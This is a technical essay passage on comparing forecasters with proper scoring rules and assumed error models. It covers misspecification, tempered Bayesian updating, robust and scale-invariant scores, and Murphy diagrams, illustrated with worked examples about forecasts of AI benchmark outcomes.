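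Patton also compared real forecasts of US inflation one year ahead, from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts did best, followed by the Survey of Professional Forecasters and then the Michigan survey of consumers. With φ(x) = |x|^k, where k = 2 is squared error, the professionals fell behind the consumers once k was above about 3.5. For a given outcome, larger values of k penalize forecasts that are too high more heavily. The ranking of two individual professionals also reversed at a k of about 2.25. One had forecast 3.4% on average and the other 1.6%, while actual inflation averaged 2.8%, and the second did better above that value of k. A third professional beat the second at every value of k that Patton tried.

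None of the differences between the three sources was statistically significant, so the inflation data provide weaker support than the simulations. Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, later developed tests that cover a range of such losses at once.

If an outcome's distribution is symmetric, its mean and median coincide, so the same report minimizes both expected squared error and expected absolute error. Patton proves that the two scores then also rank forecasters the same way in the long run, provided that his three conditions hold. If the outcome distributions were symmetric, the reversal between A and B would have to come from the small number of questions or from a failure of one of those conditions.

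Patton concludes that scorers should announce the exact penalty in advance. This is stricter than Gneiting's advice, which also allows the scorer to name only a feature such as the mean. A forecaster with a misspecified model can use the extra information. In Patton's example, the outcome is the square of some variable plus noise, and a forecaster fits a straight line to it. The best slope is 2 under squared error, 1 under a loss that gives more weight to low forecasts, and 4 under one that gives more weight to high forecasts. A correctly specified model would have the same best parameters under all three.

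### A score as cost and a score as evidence

Defenders of separation can accept all these correspondences and still deny that the scorer has assumed anything about the errors. A score can express the loss from each error instead of how often errors happen. Suppose a firm must order servers before it knows the demand. Each server it is short costs 9, and each idle server costs 1. Its loss is ten times the pinball score at level 0.9, and its best order is the 90th percentile of demand. The same formula is the log-likelihood of an asymmetric Laplace distribution whose density falls nine times as fast above the forecast as below it. But the firm took the 9 and the 1 from its accounts, so it need not believe that demand follows this distribution.

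Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general way to build proper scores, a method that earlier statisticians had studied. It starts with any set of possible actions and a loss for each combination of action and outcome. The forecast's score is the loss from the action that has the lowest expected loss under the forecast. This score is proper if such an action always exists. The method requires a choice of losses but no error distribution. It also turns the improper score that added the forecast's variance to its squared error into plain squared error, without assuming a normal distribution.

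Lindgren describes a score for which both readings are available. The Dawid–Sebastiani score of a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

(y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²

For normal forecasts, this score equals twice the negative log score plus a constant. But it is proper for any distribution with a finite variance, so using it does not commit the scorer to normal errors.

Hodson and colleagues also distinguish between choosing a score for its value in some use, such as reducing flood damage, and choosing it to lose as little information as possible. They prefer the second approach for models with many uses, such as climate models, and argue that losing information is a disadvantage however people use the model. Patton's results limit this argument, because when every available model is wrong, the one with the best log score may not be the best one for a particular decision.

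The reply therefore succeeds as an account of harm. If the harm from a miss grows with its square, A's forecasts did less harm than B's, whatever distribution the errors came from. The reply is much weaker when someone uses the score as evidence about whose model is right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that A's model is right rather than B's should change by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to the outcomes. A's lead of 1.04 in total squared error is not such a ratio, and its size depends on the unit. If the misses are in hours, the same lead is 3,744 in squared minutes. This doesn't matter for measuring harm, because the harm per squared unit changes to match, but the strength of the evidence can't depend on the unit. Dividing by 2σ² removes the unit but introduces a normal error model. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that model gives evidence of 8 to 1 for A. With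 Laplace errors averaging 0.5 in size, the evidence is 3.3 to 1 for B, and with the Student-t distribution it is 6 to 1 for B.

The scorer need not supply an error model if the forecasters state full distributions, because the log score then compares the probabilities the forecasters themselves gave to the outcome. Other proper scores do not measure evidence in this way. In the benchmark example, Ruth had the better CRPS, although the outcome was 3.7 times as likely under Omar's distribution. With enough questions, CRPS will favour a forecaster who always reports the true distribution, but the size of a CRPS lead is not a likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two fully stated distributions can beat one based on the likelihood ratio at the same rate of false alarms.

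For point forecasts, the scorer can judge a lead by how much the difference in penalty varies from question to question. Giacomini and White (2006) developed tests for comparing forecasts when the models behind them may be misspecified, in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. Their tests keep estimation error in the comparison even as the sample grows. A similar but simple calculation divides the average difference in penalty by its standard error. A leads B by 0.46 standard errors in squared error, and B leads A by 0.43 in absolute error. Neither lead is meaningful evidence, and a standard error from only five questions is itself unreliable.

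This calculation doesn't require a distribution for the forecasters' errors, but it addresses a different question, namely which forecaster will have the lower average penalty on similar questions. It also shows how much the error models contributed to the odds. The 8 to 1 odds for A depend on assuming that a miss of 1.5 is very rare, and five questions are too few to establish that.

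## The view that one fixed error model is good enough

If five questions are too few to estimate how common large misses are, the scorer can choose an error model before the contest starts and keep to it. For example, the scorer might put a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around everyone's central guess and add up the log scores. Supporters of this view claim that the model is close enough for a fair comparison, though not exact, and that the alternatives are worse when there are few outcomes.

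### The case for fixing it in advance

Many predictions about AI are a single number or year, and a fixed error model lets the scorer compare all of them by log score.

It also stops anyone from choosing a flattering spread after seeing the outcomes. A proper score cannot prevent this for point forecasts, which come without a spread. Under a normal distribution, the standard deviation that makes a miss most likely is the size of the miss itself. In the earlier example, A missed all five questions by 0.5, while B missed four by 0.1 and one by 1.5. If each could pick the best normal spread for every question afterwards, B would lead by

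5 ln 0.5 − (4 ln 0.1 + ln 1.5) = 5.3 nats

or about 208 to 1. Under any common normal spread, A leads.

A milder form of this problem arises whenever someone judges an error model on the outcomes used to fit it. In Lindgren's simulation, the most flexible model had a Dawid–Sebastiani score of 0.94 on the 20 observations used for fitting, compared with 1.00 for the true model (lower is better). The true model did better on new data.

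A dozen outcomes are also too few to estimate a spread precisely, so a sensible guess can do as well as an estimate. Suppose errors are normal with an average of zero, and the scorer estimates their standard deviation from 12 past errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 1.65 times the estimate. Using the estimate instead of the true value worsens the score by 0.057 nats per question on average, about as much as fixing a spread 30% too large. With only five past errors, the loss is 0.23 nats, about the same as with a fixed spread 75% too large.

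The shape of the distribution is even harder to learn. If the errors really follow a Laplace distribution, the closest normal distribution scores only 0.072 nats worse per question on average. Twelve outcomes then favour the Laplace by an average of 0.87 nats, a likelihood ratio of 2.4, and the average evidence reaches 20 to 1 only after about 41 outcomes.

### What a wrong likelihood still gets right

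Econometricians use the term quasi-maximum likelihood for fitting a model by maximum likelihood while accepting that the model is only an approximation. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) showed that the fitted parameters still converge as data accumulate, under certain regularity conditions. They converge to the values that minimize the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

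Lecture notes from Stanford University outline why maximizing the likelihood, given enough data, also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. As data accumulate, the model's average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, which is lower than the true distribution's by exactly that divergence. For example, if errors follow a Laplace distribution with an average size of 0.5, a fitted normal distribution converges to one with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.71. Its shape is still wrong, but no other normal distribution has a better expected log score.

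The closest model by this measure need not be the best by another score, so a forecaster with a wrong model might fit it to the score the scorer will use, as in Patton's straight-line example. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) tested this on simulated financial returns with heavier tails than their normal error model allowed. Matching the fit to the score worked as intended when the model could adjust its mean. When they held the mean at zero, the benefit was no longer assured, because the forecast could not shift towards extreme returns.

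A normal likelihood has a further advantage for estimating means. Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved that it recovers the true mean even when the errors are not normal, as long as the model for the mean is correctly specified. That condition requires some setting of the parameters to give the right mean in every circumstance. Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, which is nothing like a bell curve. If the model's mean is m, the expected log-likelihood is

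−[(m − 2)² + 16]/(2σ²) − ln(σ√(2π))

because the outcome has a mean of 2 and a variance of 16. The best m is 2, whatever value the scorer gives σ. A Laplace likelihood would lead to 0, the median. Gourieroux and colleagues proved that the same guarantee holds for the exponential families, the distributions behind the Bregman losses, and essentially for no others.

Rankings are similarly robust. If every forecaster is scored using a normal error model with the same spread, the one with the lowest expected squared error ranks first in the long run, whatever the spread and whatever the true shape of the errors.

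The Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ², extends this robustness to the spread. If the true distribution has mean m and standard deviation s, a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ has an expected score of

[s² + (m − μ)²]/σ² + ln σ²

Minimizing this over μ gives μ = m. That leaves s²/σ² + ln σ², which is smallest at σ = s. This argument, from Lindgren, assumes only that the true distribution has finite variance.

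The score is proper but not strictly proper, because any two forecasts with the same mean and standard deviation get the same score. In the earlier case with peaks near 40 and 80, the single normal distribution lost 1.6 nats on the log score, but on this score it does almost the same as the true distribution.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score only partly supports the case for a fixed error model. It shows that a scorer can safely use a formula based on the normal shape, but each forecaster still chooses σ. If the scorer fixes σ for everyone, the score reduces to squared error and no longer tests anyone's stated uncertainty. Omar's wide spread, which put him ahead of Ruth on the log score, would then have no effect.

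### The spread sets the strength of the evidence

With normal errors and a common standard deviation σ, A's lead of 1.04 in total squared error becomes a lead of 1.04/(2σ²) nats. Fixing σ at 0.3 gives A a lead of 5.78 nats, or about 323 to 1. Fixing it at 1 gives a lead of 0.52 nats, or about 1.7 to 1. A is ahead either way, but the scorer's choice of σ determines how strong the evidence is.

The outcomes can help a scorer rule out some bad error models. The normal spread that best fits all ten misses is 0.59, which gives A odds of 4.3 to 1. The misses are about 2,500 times as likely under that spread as under 0.3, so the scorer has good reason to reject 0.3, which gave odds of 323 to 1. But the misses are only 1.1 times as likely under a spread of 0.7 as under 0.5, so they barely help the scorer choose between those two, even though 0.7 gives A odds of 2.9 to 1 and 0.5 gives 8 to 1.

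With a heavy-tailed shape, even the ranking can depend on the spread. Under the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, B leads by 1.79 nats at a scale of 0.3, the two are level at 0.5, and A leads by 0.35 nats at 1. When the scale is large, all the misses are moderate relative to it, and the penalty for moderate misses is close to squared error. A scorer who uses heavy tails to guard against outliers therefore has to choose the spread more carefully than one who uses a normal distribution.

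A wrong spread also distorts significance tests. White warned that the standard tests, including the likelihood-ratio test, are invalid when the model is misspecified, and supplied more general ones. Suppose a scorer tests whether a forecaster's errors average zero, using a normal error model with its spread fixed at half the true value. The test statistic comes out four times too large, so a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 33% of the time. Dividing the statistic by four would correct it, but the scorer would first have to estimate the true spread from the data. *Robust confidence distributions from proper scoring rules* (Ruli, Ventura and Musio, 2021) uses a similar rescaling for tests based on proper scores other than the log score.

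More data may not solve the problem if all the models are wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a fair coin and two models of it, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. The models are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that heads and tails differ by at least 10, which makes the odds at least a million to one in favour of one of the models. If either model were true, the chance of such odds in favour of the other would be at most one in a million.

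### When some questions are noisier than others

A single spread for all questions can let the noisiest one decide the total. Suppose two forecasters, C and D, answer ten questions. On nine of them, outcomes typically stray from a good forecast by 1 unit, and on the tenth by 10. C misses each of the nine by 0.5 and D misses each by 1.5. On the tenth, C misses by 12 and D by 10. Their total squared errors are

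C: 9 × 0.5² + 12² = 146.25
D: 9 × 1.5² + 10² = 120.25

D wins because of one question, even though a gap of 2 is small on that question and C was three times as accurate on the rest. The result depends on the error model.

| Standard deviation in the error model | Leader | Lead in nats | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every question | D | 13.0 | 440,000 to 1 |
| 3.3 on every question | D | 1.2 | 3.3 to 1 |
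| 1 on nine questions, 10 on the tenth | C | 8.8 | 6,500 to 1 |

The middle row uses the common spread that matches the average variance across the ten questions. This spread makes the odds less extreme but does not change the winner.

One model in Lindgren's simulation uses the same average and the same scatter for every observation. Its average Dawid–Sebastiani score on new data was 6.35, compared with 1.08 for the true model. A few outlying observations accounted for most of the penalty.

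Assuming a common spread when noise is unequal also wastes information, even if the estimate is right in the long run. Suppose a forecaster has the same bias on every question, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on half the questions and 5 on the other half. A scorer who assumes one spread estimates the bias with a simple average of the errors. For the same precision, this average needs about 6.8 times as many questions as one that weights each error by the inverse of its variance.

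A defender of fixed error models can reply that the scorer should first put the questions on a common scale, for instance by dividing each error by how much the forecast quantity has varied in the past. The scorer can still announce this rule in advance and apply it to everyone. But the rule requires an estimate of spread for each question, and a new benchmark has no past data for making one.

### When questions share causes

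Adding up log scores treats the errors on different questions as independent. AI outcomes in the same year are unlikely to be independent, because they share causes. A better training method could raise results on many benchmarks at once, and a shortage of computing power could limit them all.

If n errors have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. They therefore carry as much information about a common bias as

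n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. For ten questions with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more questions of the same kind helps little, since the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and a scorer would need outcomes from many years to estimate the real one.

The choice of error model can greatly change the strength of the evidence. Suppose an optimist's forecasts are one standard deviation above a pessimist's on all ten questions, and every outcome matches the optimist's forecast exactly. Each question then gives the optimist a lead of 0.5 nats. If errors are independent, the total lead is 5 nats, or 148 to 1. Under a joint normal distribution with correlations of 0.5, it is 5/5.5 = 0.91 nats, or 2.5 to 1, because one good year for AI could have raised all ten outcomes together.

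Correlation can also strengthen the evidence. If the optimist were above the pessimist on five questions and below on the other five, a shared surprise would help each of them on five questions. The correct lead would then be 10 nats, twice the figure under independence. The independence assumption is most misleading when one forecaster expects faster progress than the other on every question, which is a common kind of disagreement about AI.

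A scorer who avoids likelihoods faces the same difficulty. Lindgren estimates the uncertainty in an average score difference from how much the differences vary between questions, with a formula that leaves out any correlation between them. If the differences on ten questions have pairwise correlations of 0.5, this standard error is about 3.3 times too small, because the part they share in a single year does not add to the variation between questions.

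### Constant noise and overly complex models

White's result concerns convergence to the best available approximation. Shalizi notes in his review of White's later book that it covers forms of misspecification that prevent even this weaker kind of convergence. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) studied a case where an ordinary regression did badly because it assumed the same noise everywhere.

The models predicted a quantity y from between 0 and 50 variables. Each assumed normal noise with the same variance for every observation, though the value of that variance was not fixed in advance. A coin toss determined how each observation was simulated. On heads, y and all the variables were exactly zero. On tails, y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus normal noise with a variance of 1/20. The models thus had the right formula for the mean, and only their assumption of constant noise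 was wrong. The best model used the four relevant variables and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of observation.

A Bayesian analysis gives each model a prior probability, multiplies it by the likelihood of the data, and rescales the results into posterior probabilities. The analysis worked very well when the noise really was constant. With the mixed data, the posterior favoured models with far too many variables. Up to about 100 observations, the expected squared error of the analysis's predictions was roughly three times that of the best model. The predictions were also overconfident, with larger errors than the posterior implied. The analysis eventually recovered, but this took more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50.

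Half of the observations lay exactly where the best model predicted, and these apparently harmless points caused the trouble without any outliers. The complex models nearly agree at the noiseless point and disagree elsewhere, so their average is narrow at that point and wide elsewhere. This average matches the changing noise better than any single model with constant noise can, so it gets an excellent log score even though the models in it predict the mean badly.

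Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, the average led the best single model by about 30 nats after some 90 observations. If the models and the prior had been correct, the average would have led a model drawn from the prior by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K), which is about one in ten trillion for 30 nats. A lead that large is therefore evidence that the error model is wrong.

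To repair this, they raised the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. Ordinary Bayesian analysis uses η = 1, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. For normal errors with a fixed variance, a learning rate of η has the same effect on the models' relative probabilities as dividing the variance by η. A rate of 0.4, which was about right in one of their examples with 100 observations, is equivalent to making the standard deviation 1.6 times as large.

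To choose η, they tried a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, they went through the data in order, computed the posterior from the earlier observations, and used it to predict the next one. They averaged the individual models' log-score penalties over the posterior and chose the η with the lowest total. Scoring the averaged forecast instead would have favoured values near 1, because that forecast benefits from hypercompression. With the chosen η, the analysis soon settled on the right number of variables and predicted far better than the ordinary method. When the noise was constant, it did only slightly worse.

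Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example "evilly", and they do not prove that the failure would persist with unlimited data and variables. The effects were smaller when the easy observations had a little noise. Grünwald and van Ommen cite later work in which the repair improved results on several real data sets, but they say in the paper's supplement that a lower learning rate cannot fix every problem caused by misspecification.

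In the longer version of the study, Grünwald and van Ommen found that ordinary Bayesian averaging over models did work on these data when they fixed the noise variance well above its best value. Overestimating the spread also hurts the log score less than underestimating it. With normal errors, a spread 1.5 times too large worsens the score by 0.13 nats per question, while one 1.5 times too small worsens it by 0.22. A scorer who has to fix one spread for everyone should therefore err on the large side.

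## The view that several error models should be used

Using one large fixed spread gives some protection against overconfidence, but the assumed shape of the errors may still be wrong, and the right spread may differ between questions. A scorer who doesn't trust any single error model can use several, or choose a score that depends less on any one of them. Each method has drawbacks and still relies on some assumptions.

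### Estimating the spread from earlier rounds

If the contest has run before, the scorer can estimate the spread of errors from earlier rounds instead of guessing it. The scorer averages the squared errors, takes the square root, and uses the result as the standard deviation of a normal error model in the next round. Nobody can adjust this number to suit a forecaster, because the scorer computes it before the new outcomes arrive.

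The scorer can also allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread. Suppose past errors are normal with an average of zero, and the scorer starts with a uniform prior on the logarithm of the spread. The next error then has a Student-t distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are past errors. With five past errors, using this distribution instead of a normal one with the estimated spread reduces the average loss on the next question from 0.23 nats to 0.10. With 12 past errors, it reduces the loss from 0.057 to 0.042.

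The method assumes that the next round will resemble the earlier ones. If the true spread of normally distributed errors doubles, using even a perfect estimate of the old spread lowers the score by 0.81 nats per question.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A scorer who worries about rare large misses can use a heavy-tailed distribution from the start. If the errors are normal, the best-fitting Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom loses only 0.04 nats per question, whereas the best-fitting normal distribution loses 0.19 nats per question if the errors follow that Student-t distribution.

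The two models differ most in how fast the log-score penalty grows. For a large miss, it grows with the square of the miss under the normal distribution but only with its logarithm under the Student-t. Bolin and Wallin (2019) compare such growth rates for the log score and CRPS in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. CRPS grows in proportion to the miss for both normal and Laplace forecasts, so it is less sensitive to outliers than the log score for normal forecasts but not for Laplace ones.

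The scorer still has to choose a scale. In the earlier comparison, A missed five questions by 0.5 each, while B missed four by 0.1 and one by 1.5. Under the Student-t model, B scored better at a scale of 0.3 and A scored better at a scale of 1.

### Averaging over error models

The scorer can use several error models instead of one, giving each a weight so that the weights add up to one. The scorer computes the likelihood of a forecaster's misses under each model, takes the weighted average of these likelihoods, and takes the logarithm of that average. The table applies this to A and B with three equally weighted models.

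| Error model | A's log-likelihood | B's log-likelihood | Lead in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 | −5.52 | −11.30 | A by 5.78 |
| Laplace, scale 0.3 | −5.78 | −3.78 | B by 2.00 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.3 | −5.54 | −3.74 | B by 1.80 |
| Average of the three likelihoods | −5.61 | −4.17 | B by 1.44 |

The last row comes from

A: ln[(e^−5.52 + e^−5.78 + e^−5.54)/3] = −5.61
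B: ln[(e^−11.30 + e^−3.78 + e^−3.74)/3] = −4.17

B leads by about 1.4 nats, or 4.2 to 1. Under the normal model, B's large miss is almost impossible, so that model adds almost nothing to B's average likelihood. Giving it a third of the weight therefore lowers B's score by about 0.4 nats. The scorer must average the likelihoods, not their logarithms. Averaging the logarithms would put A ahead by 0.66 nats, because one very low value could outweigh the other two.

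When three models are averaged with equal weights, the average likelihood is at least a third of the highest one, so the log score is at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, below that of the best model on the list. With k models the limit is ln k, regardless of the number of questions.

The result still depends on which models the scorer includes. If the list contains three equally weighted normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, A leads by 1.4 nats, or 4.1 to 1. No weighting of normal distributions could put B ahead, because A leads whenever the same normal spread is applied to both. The scale also matters. If the scorer keeps the normal, Laplace and Student-t shapes but sets all three scales to 1, A leads by 0.09 nats, almost a tie.

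The weights matter less in this example. With the original three models, if the Laplace and the Student-t have equal weight, A comes out ahead only when the normal model has more than 83% of the total weight.

A Bayesian normally reads each weight as the probability that a model is true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, repeat an older objection that nobody can sensibly assign such probabilities while believing every model on the list is false. The scorer can answer that the ln k limit holds even if every model is false. But the limit only compares the average with the best model on the list, which may itself be poor. The average can also have an excellent log score when the models in it predict the mean badly, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression example.

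### Tempered likelihood and general Bayesian updating

A scorer who thinks an error model overstates the evidence can temper the likelihood by raising it to a power between 0 and 1, as Grünwald and van Ommen did. Under a single error model, this shrinks the lead but never changes the winner. At a power of 0.5, A's lead under the normal model with a standard deviation of 0.3 falls from 5.78 nats to 2.89, and the odds fall from 323:1 to 18:1.

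Bissiri and colleagues go further and remove the likelihood altogether. They start with a loss l(θ, x), which measures how badly a candidate value θ fits the data x, and a prior π(θ). Their updated belief is

π(θ | x) ∝ exp[−w l(θ, x)] π(θ)

where w is a positive number that the analyst chooses. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, this is Bayes' theorem.

The formula gives the distribution of beliefs that minimizes w times the average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues prove that this penalty must be the Kullback-Leibler divergence if updating on the outcomes one at a time is to give the same beliefs as updating on them all at once. An analyst who wants to learn about a median can therefore use absolute error as the loss without claiming that the data follow a Laplace distribution.

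When A and B are the two candidates, the log odds change by w times the difference in total loss. Squared error multiplies the odds for A by exp(1.04w), while absolute error multiplies the odds for B by exp(0.6w).

The update now depends on w, the weight given to the loss. A probability density must integrate to one, which fixes its scale, but a loss multiplied by ten is still equivalent to the original. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore stresses that the analyst must calibrate the loss against the prior and be willing to bet at the resulting odds.

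Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set w and do not recommend one over the others. One way sets the expected loss from the data equal to the expected loss from the prior. For squared error with a normal prior, this gives w = 1/(2σ²), the same factor that a normal error model would give. Here σ² is the variance of the data, which the analyst can estimate from the residuals.

Another way to set w is to decide how much the odds should move in one imagined case, and then use the same w in every other case. Suppose the scorer decides that a lead of 1 in total squared error should multiply the odds by 3. Then w is ln 3, or 1.10, and A's lead of 1.04 gives odds of 3.1 to 1. A normal error model with a standard deviation of 0.67 gives the same odds, so choosing w has the same effect as choosing that standard deviation, even though the scorer hasn't said that errors are normal.

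### Limiting the effect of one large miss

Some proper scores put a ceiling on the penalty for a single miss. Ruli and colleagues use the Tsallis score. For a forecast density f and outcome y it is

(γ − 1) ∫ f(t)^γ dt − γ f(y)^(γ−1), with γ above 1,

where lower is better. As γ approaches 1, the score ranks forecasters in the same way as the log score. With larger values, a very large miss makes f(y)^(γ−1) almost zero, and after that a still larger miss costs hardly anything more.

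With a normal error model that has a standard deviation of 0.3, and with γ set to 2, the integral is the same for everyone, so the forecaster with the higher total density at the outcomes wins. A's total is 5 × 0.33 = 1.66. B's four small misses have a density of 1.26 each and the large one has practically none, for a total of 5.03. B wins easily, although the log score with the same error model strongly favours A. The winner changes from A to B as γ rises past about 1.13.

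Ruli and colleagues describe γ as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. If errors are normal with a known spread, estimating their mean with γ = 2 takes 54% more observations to reach the same precision as the log score. The increase is 19% at γ = 1.5 and 1% at γ = 1.1. The ranking also still depends on the assumed spread. With γ = 2, A ranks first again once the standard deviation in the error model exceeds about 0.83.

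Bolin and Wallin cap CRPS in a similar way. CRPS equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. In their robust version, any distance greater than a cut-off c counts as c. This version remains proper for full distributions. If the cut-off is 1 and the point forecasts are treated as certain, A's total is 2.5 and B's falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

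For point forecasts, the cut-off changes the best report. Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4, and 10 or 20 with probability 0.3 each. The median is 10, but with a cut-off of 1, the expected penalty is 0.7 for reporting 10 and 0.6 for reporting 0. A scorer who asks for medians should therefore not cap the penalty.

A single cut-off also suits some questions better than others. It limits the effect of misses that are large in absolute terms, but a miss of 0.5 can be a gross error on a question where outcomes normally vary by 0.01. Ideally, the cut-off c would be proportional to the true spread of outcomes, which nobody knows. Bolin and Wallin consider it an open problem to find a proper score that protects against outliers relative to that spread.

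### Questions on different scales

Differences in scale also affect ordinary scores. Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if the penalty for a small error, measured as a fraction of the true spread, doesn't depend on that spread. The log score has this property, but the penalty grows in proportion to the spread under CRPS and with the square of the spread under squared error. If one question has ten times the spread of another, the same relative error counts ten times as much under CRPS and a hundred times as much under squared error.

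In a test on 500 simulated series of 600 observations each, with volatility that changed over time, CRPS identified the correct model considerably less often than the log score did. The alternatives were versions of the correct model with the wrong standard deviation.

Dividing each CRPS by that of a reference forecast generally makes it improper, so Bolin and Wallin divide by a quantity from the forecast itself. Let c(F) be the CRPS that a forecaster who reports F would expect if F were correct. Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, their scaled CRPS is

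CRPS(F, y)/c(F) + ln c(F)

where lower is better. Without the logarithm, a forecaster could reduce the penalty by claiming a huge spread.

To show that the scaled score is proper, suppose the true distribution is G. Since CRPS is proper, the expected CRPS of any forecast F is at least c(G), so its expected scaled score is at least c(G)/c(F) + ln c(F). This bound is smallest when c(F) = c(G), where it equals 1 + ln c(G). A forecaster gets this expected score by reporting G, so no other forecast can do better on average.

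For a normal forecast, c(F) is the standard deviation divided by √π. In the benchmark example, this is 2.26 for Ruth and 8.46 for Omar, and their scores are

Ruth: 7.76/2.26 + ln 2.26 = 4.25
Omar: 9.04/8.46 + ln 8.46 = 3.20

Omar wins, as he did on the log score, although Ruth had the better CRPS. Her miss was large compared with the spread she stated.

The scaled CRPS needs no density, so a scorer can compute it from simulated outcomes. In the volatility test, it gave almost the same results as the log score. But it cannot score a point forecast treated as certain, because c(F) is then zero. Its penalty for a large miss also has no upper limit.

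Scale invariance is not always desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of predicting disease cases in counties of different sizes, where a scale-invariant score would remove the extra weight on large counties and make each person in a small county count for more. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) examines a compromise called the root score. Its penalty for a given relative error grows with the square root of the spread, so a question with a hundred times the spread counts ten times as much.

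Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, introduce another scale-invariant version of CRPS and apply it to 6,761 expert forecasts with known answers. Differences between the quantities assessed explained more of the variation in scores than differences between the experts, which is a reason to check whether a few questions dominate a total score. They also found that CRPS penalizes poor statistical accuracy (a mismatch between stated probabilities and what happens) fairly lightly, because it is insensitive to whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

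### Comparing forecasts under every consistent score

For forecasts of a mean, the scorer can sometimes avoid choosing among the consistent scores. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that all of them are built from the same simple parts. For a threshold θ, the elementary score is

S_θ(x, y) = |y − θ| if θ lies between x and y, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an investor can pay θ for something that will turn out to be worth y, and buys if the forecast x is above θ. If x and y are on the same side of θ, the investor makes the right decision. Otherwise the investor either overpays or misses a profit, and the elementary score is the amount lost.

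Under mild conditions, every consistent score for the mean is a weighted sum of these losses. When the convex function φ behind the score is smooth, the sum is

S(x, y) = ∫ S_θ(x, y) φ″(θ) dθ

For squared error, the weight φ″ is 2 at every threshold, and integrating 2|y − θ| between x and y gives (y − x)². For the score y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, the weight is 1/θ², so low thresholds count for more. Because the weights are never negative, a forecaster who does at least as well as another on every elementary score also does at least as well under any consistent score for the mean.

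A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ, and the lower curve is better. Suppose that all five outcomes in the comparison of A and B were 10, and that every forecast was too high. A said 10.5 each time, while B said 10.1 four times and 11.5 once. Their total elementary scores are

| Threshold θ | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10.1 | 5(θ − 10) | 5(θ − 10) | Equal |
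| 10.1 to 10.5 | 5(θ − 10) | θ − 10 | B |
| 10.5 to 11.5 | 0 | θ − 10 | A |

Both curves are zero elsewhere. They cross at 10.5, so neither forecaster wins under every consistent score. An investor facing a price of 10.3 would have done better with B's forecasts, and one facing a price of 11 would have done better with A's. The total squared error, which is twice the area under each curve, is 1.25 for A and 2.29 for B. A therefore wins under squared error, but B would win under a score that gave thresholds between 10.1 and 10.5 more than about 2.1 times as much weight as those between 10.5 and 11.5.

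With real data, the scorer can tell whether one curve is never above the other by comparing them only at each stated forecast and just below it, rather than at every threshold.

Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for the professional forecasters and the Michigan consumers in Patton's inflation comparison, using 129 quarters of data. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers predicted the high inflation before 1992 more accurately. The differences were not statistically significant at any threshold, nor were they in Patton's tests.

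Over 186 quarters, professional forecasters' probabilities of a recession in the current quarter had a lower curve at every threshold than those of a model based on interest rates. The professionals therefore score better on those data under any proper score for yes/no questions. Such clear results may be uncommon. In an artificial data set with ten forecasters and 21 yes/no questions, only 3 of the 45 pairs included a forecaster who was at least as good as the other at every threshold.

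The method covers only scores for the same feature of the distribution. Absolute error is consistent for the median, so a diagram for the mean does not cover it. Medians and other percentiles have their own elementary scores, which assign a fixed penalty whenever θ falls between the forecast and the outcome. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) extends the approach to a group of related measures of financial risk. Ehm and colleagues conclude that no similarly simple set of elementary scores seems feasible for full probability forecasts with three or more possible outcomes.

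### Registering the scores in advance

Allowing several scores gives people more ways to pick a flattering result, even if every calculation is correct. A's supporters could report the normal model with a standard deviation of 0.3 and claim odds of 323 to 1. B's supporters could report the Laplace model and claim 7.4 to 1, or switch to the Tsallis score.

The scorer can prevent this by publishing the error models, with their scales and weights, before any outcomes are known, along with any values of w, γ or the cut-off and a rule for naming a winner if the scores disagree. An average with weights announced in advance is itself a single probability distribution for the misses, so nobody can adjust it later. Choosing each forecaster's best model after the event does not give a probability density, because the highest of several densities at each point integrates to more than one. It would also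 increase B's lead from 1.44 nats to 1.78.

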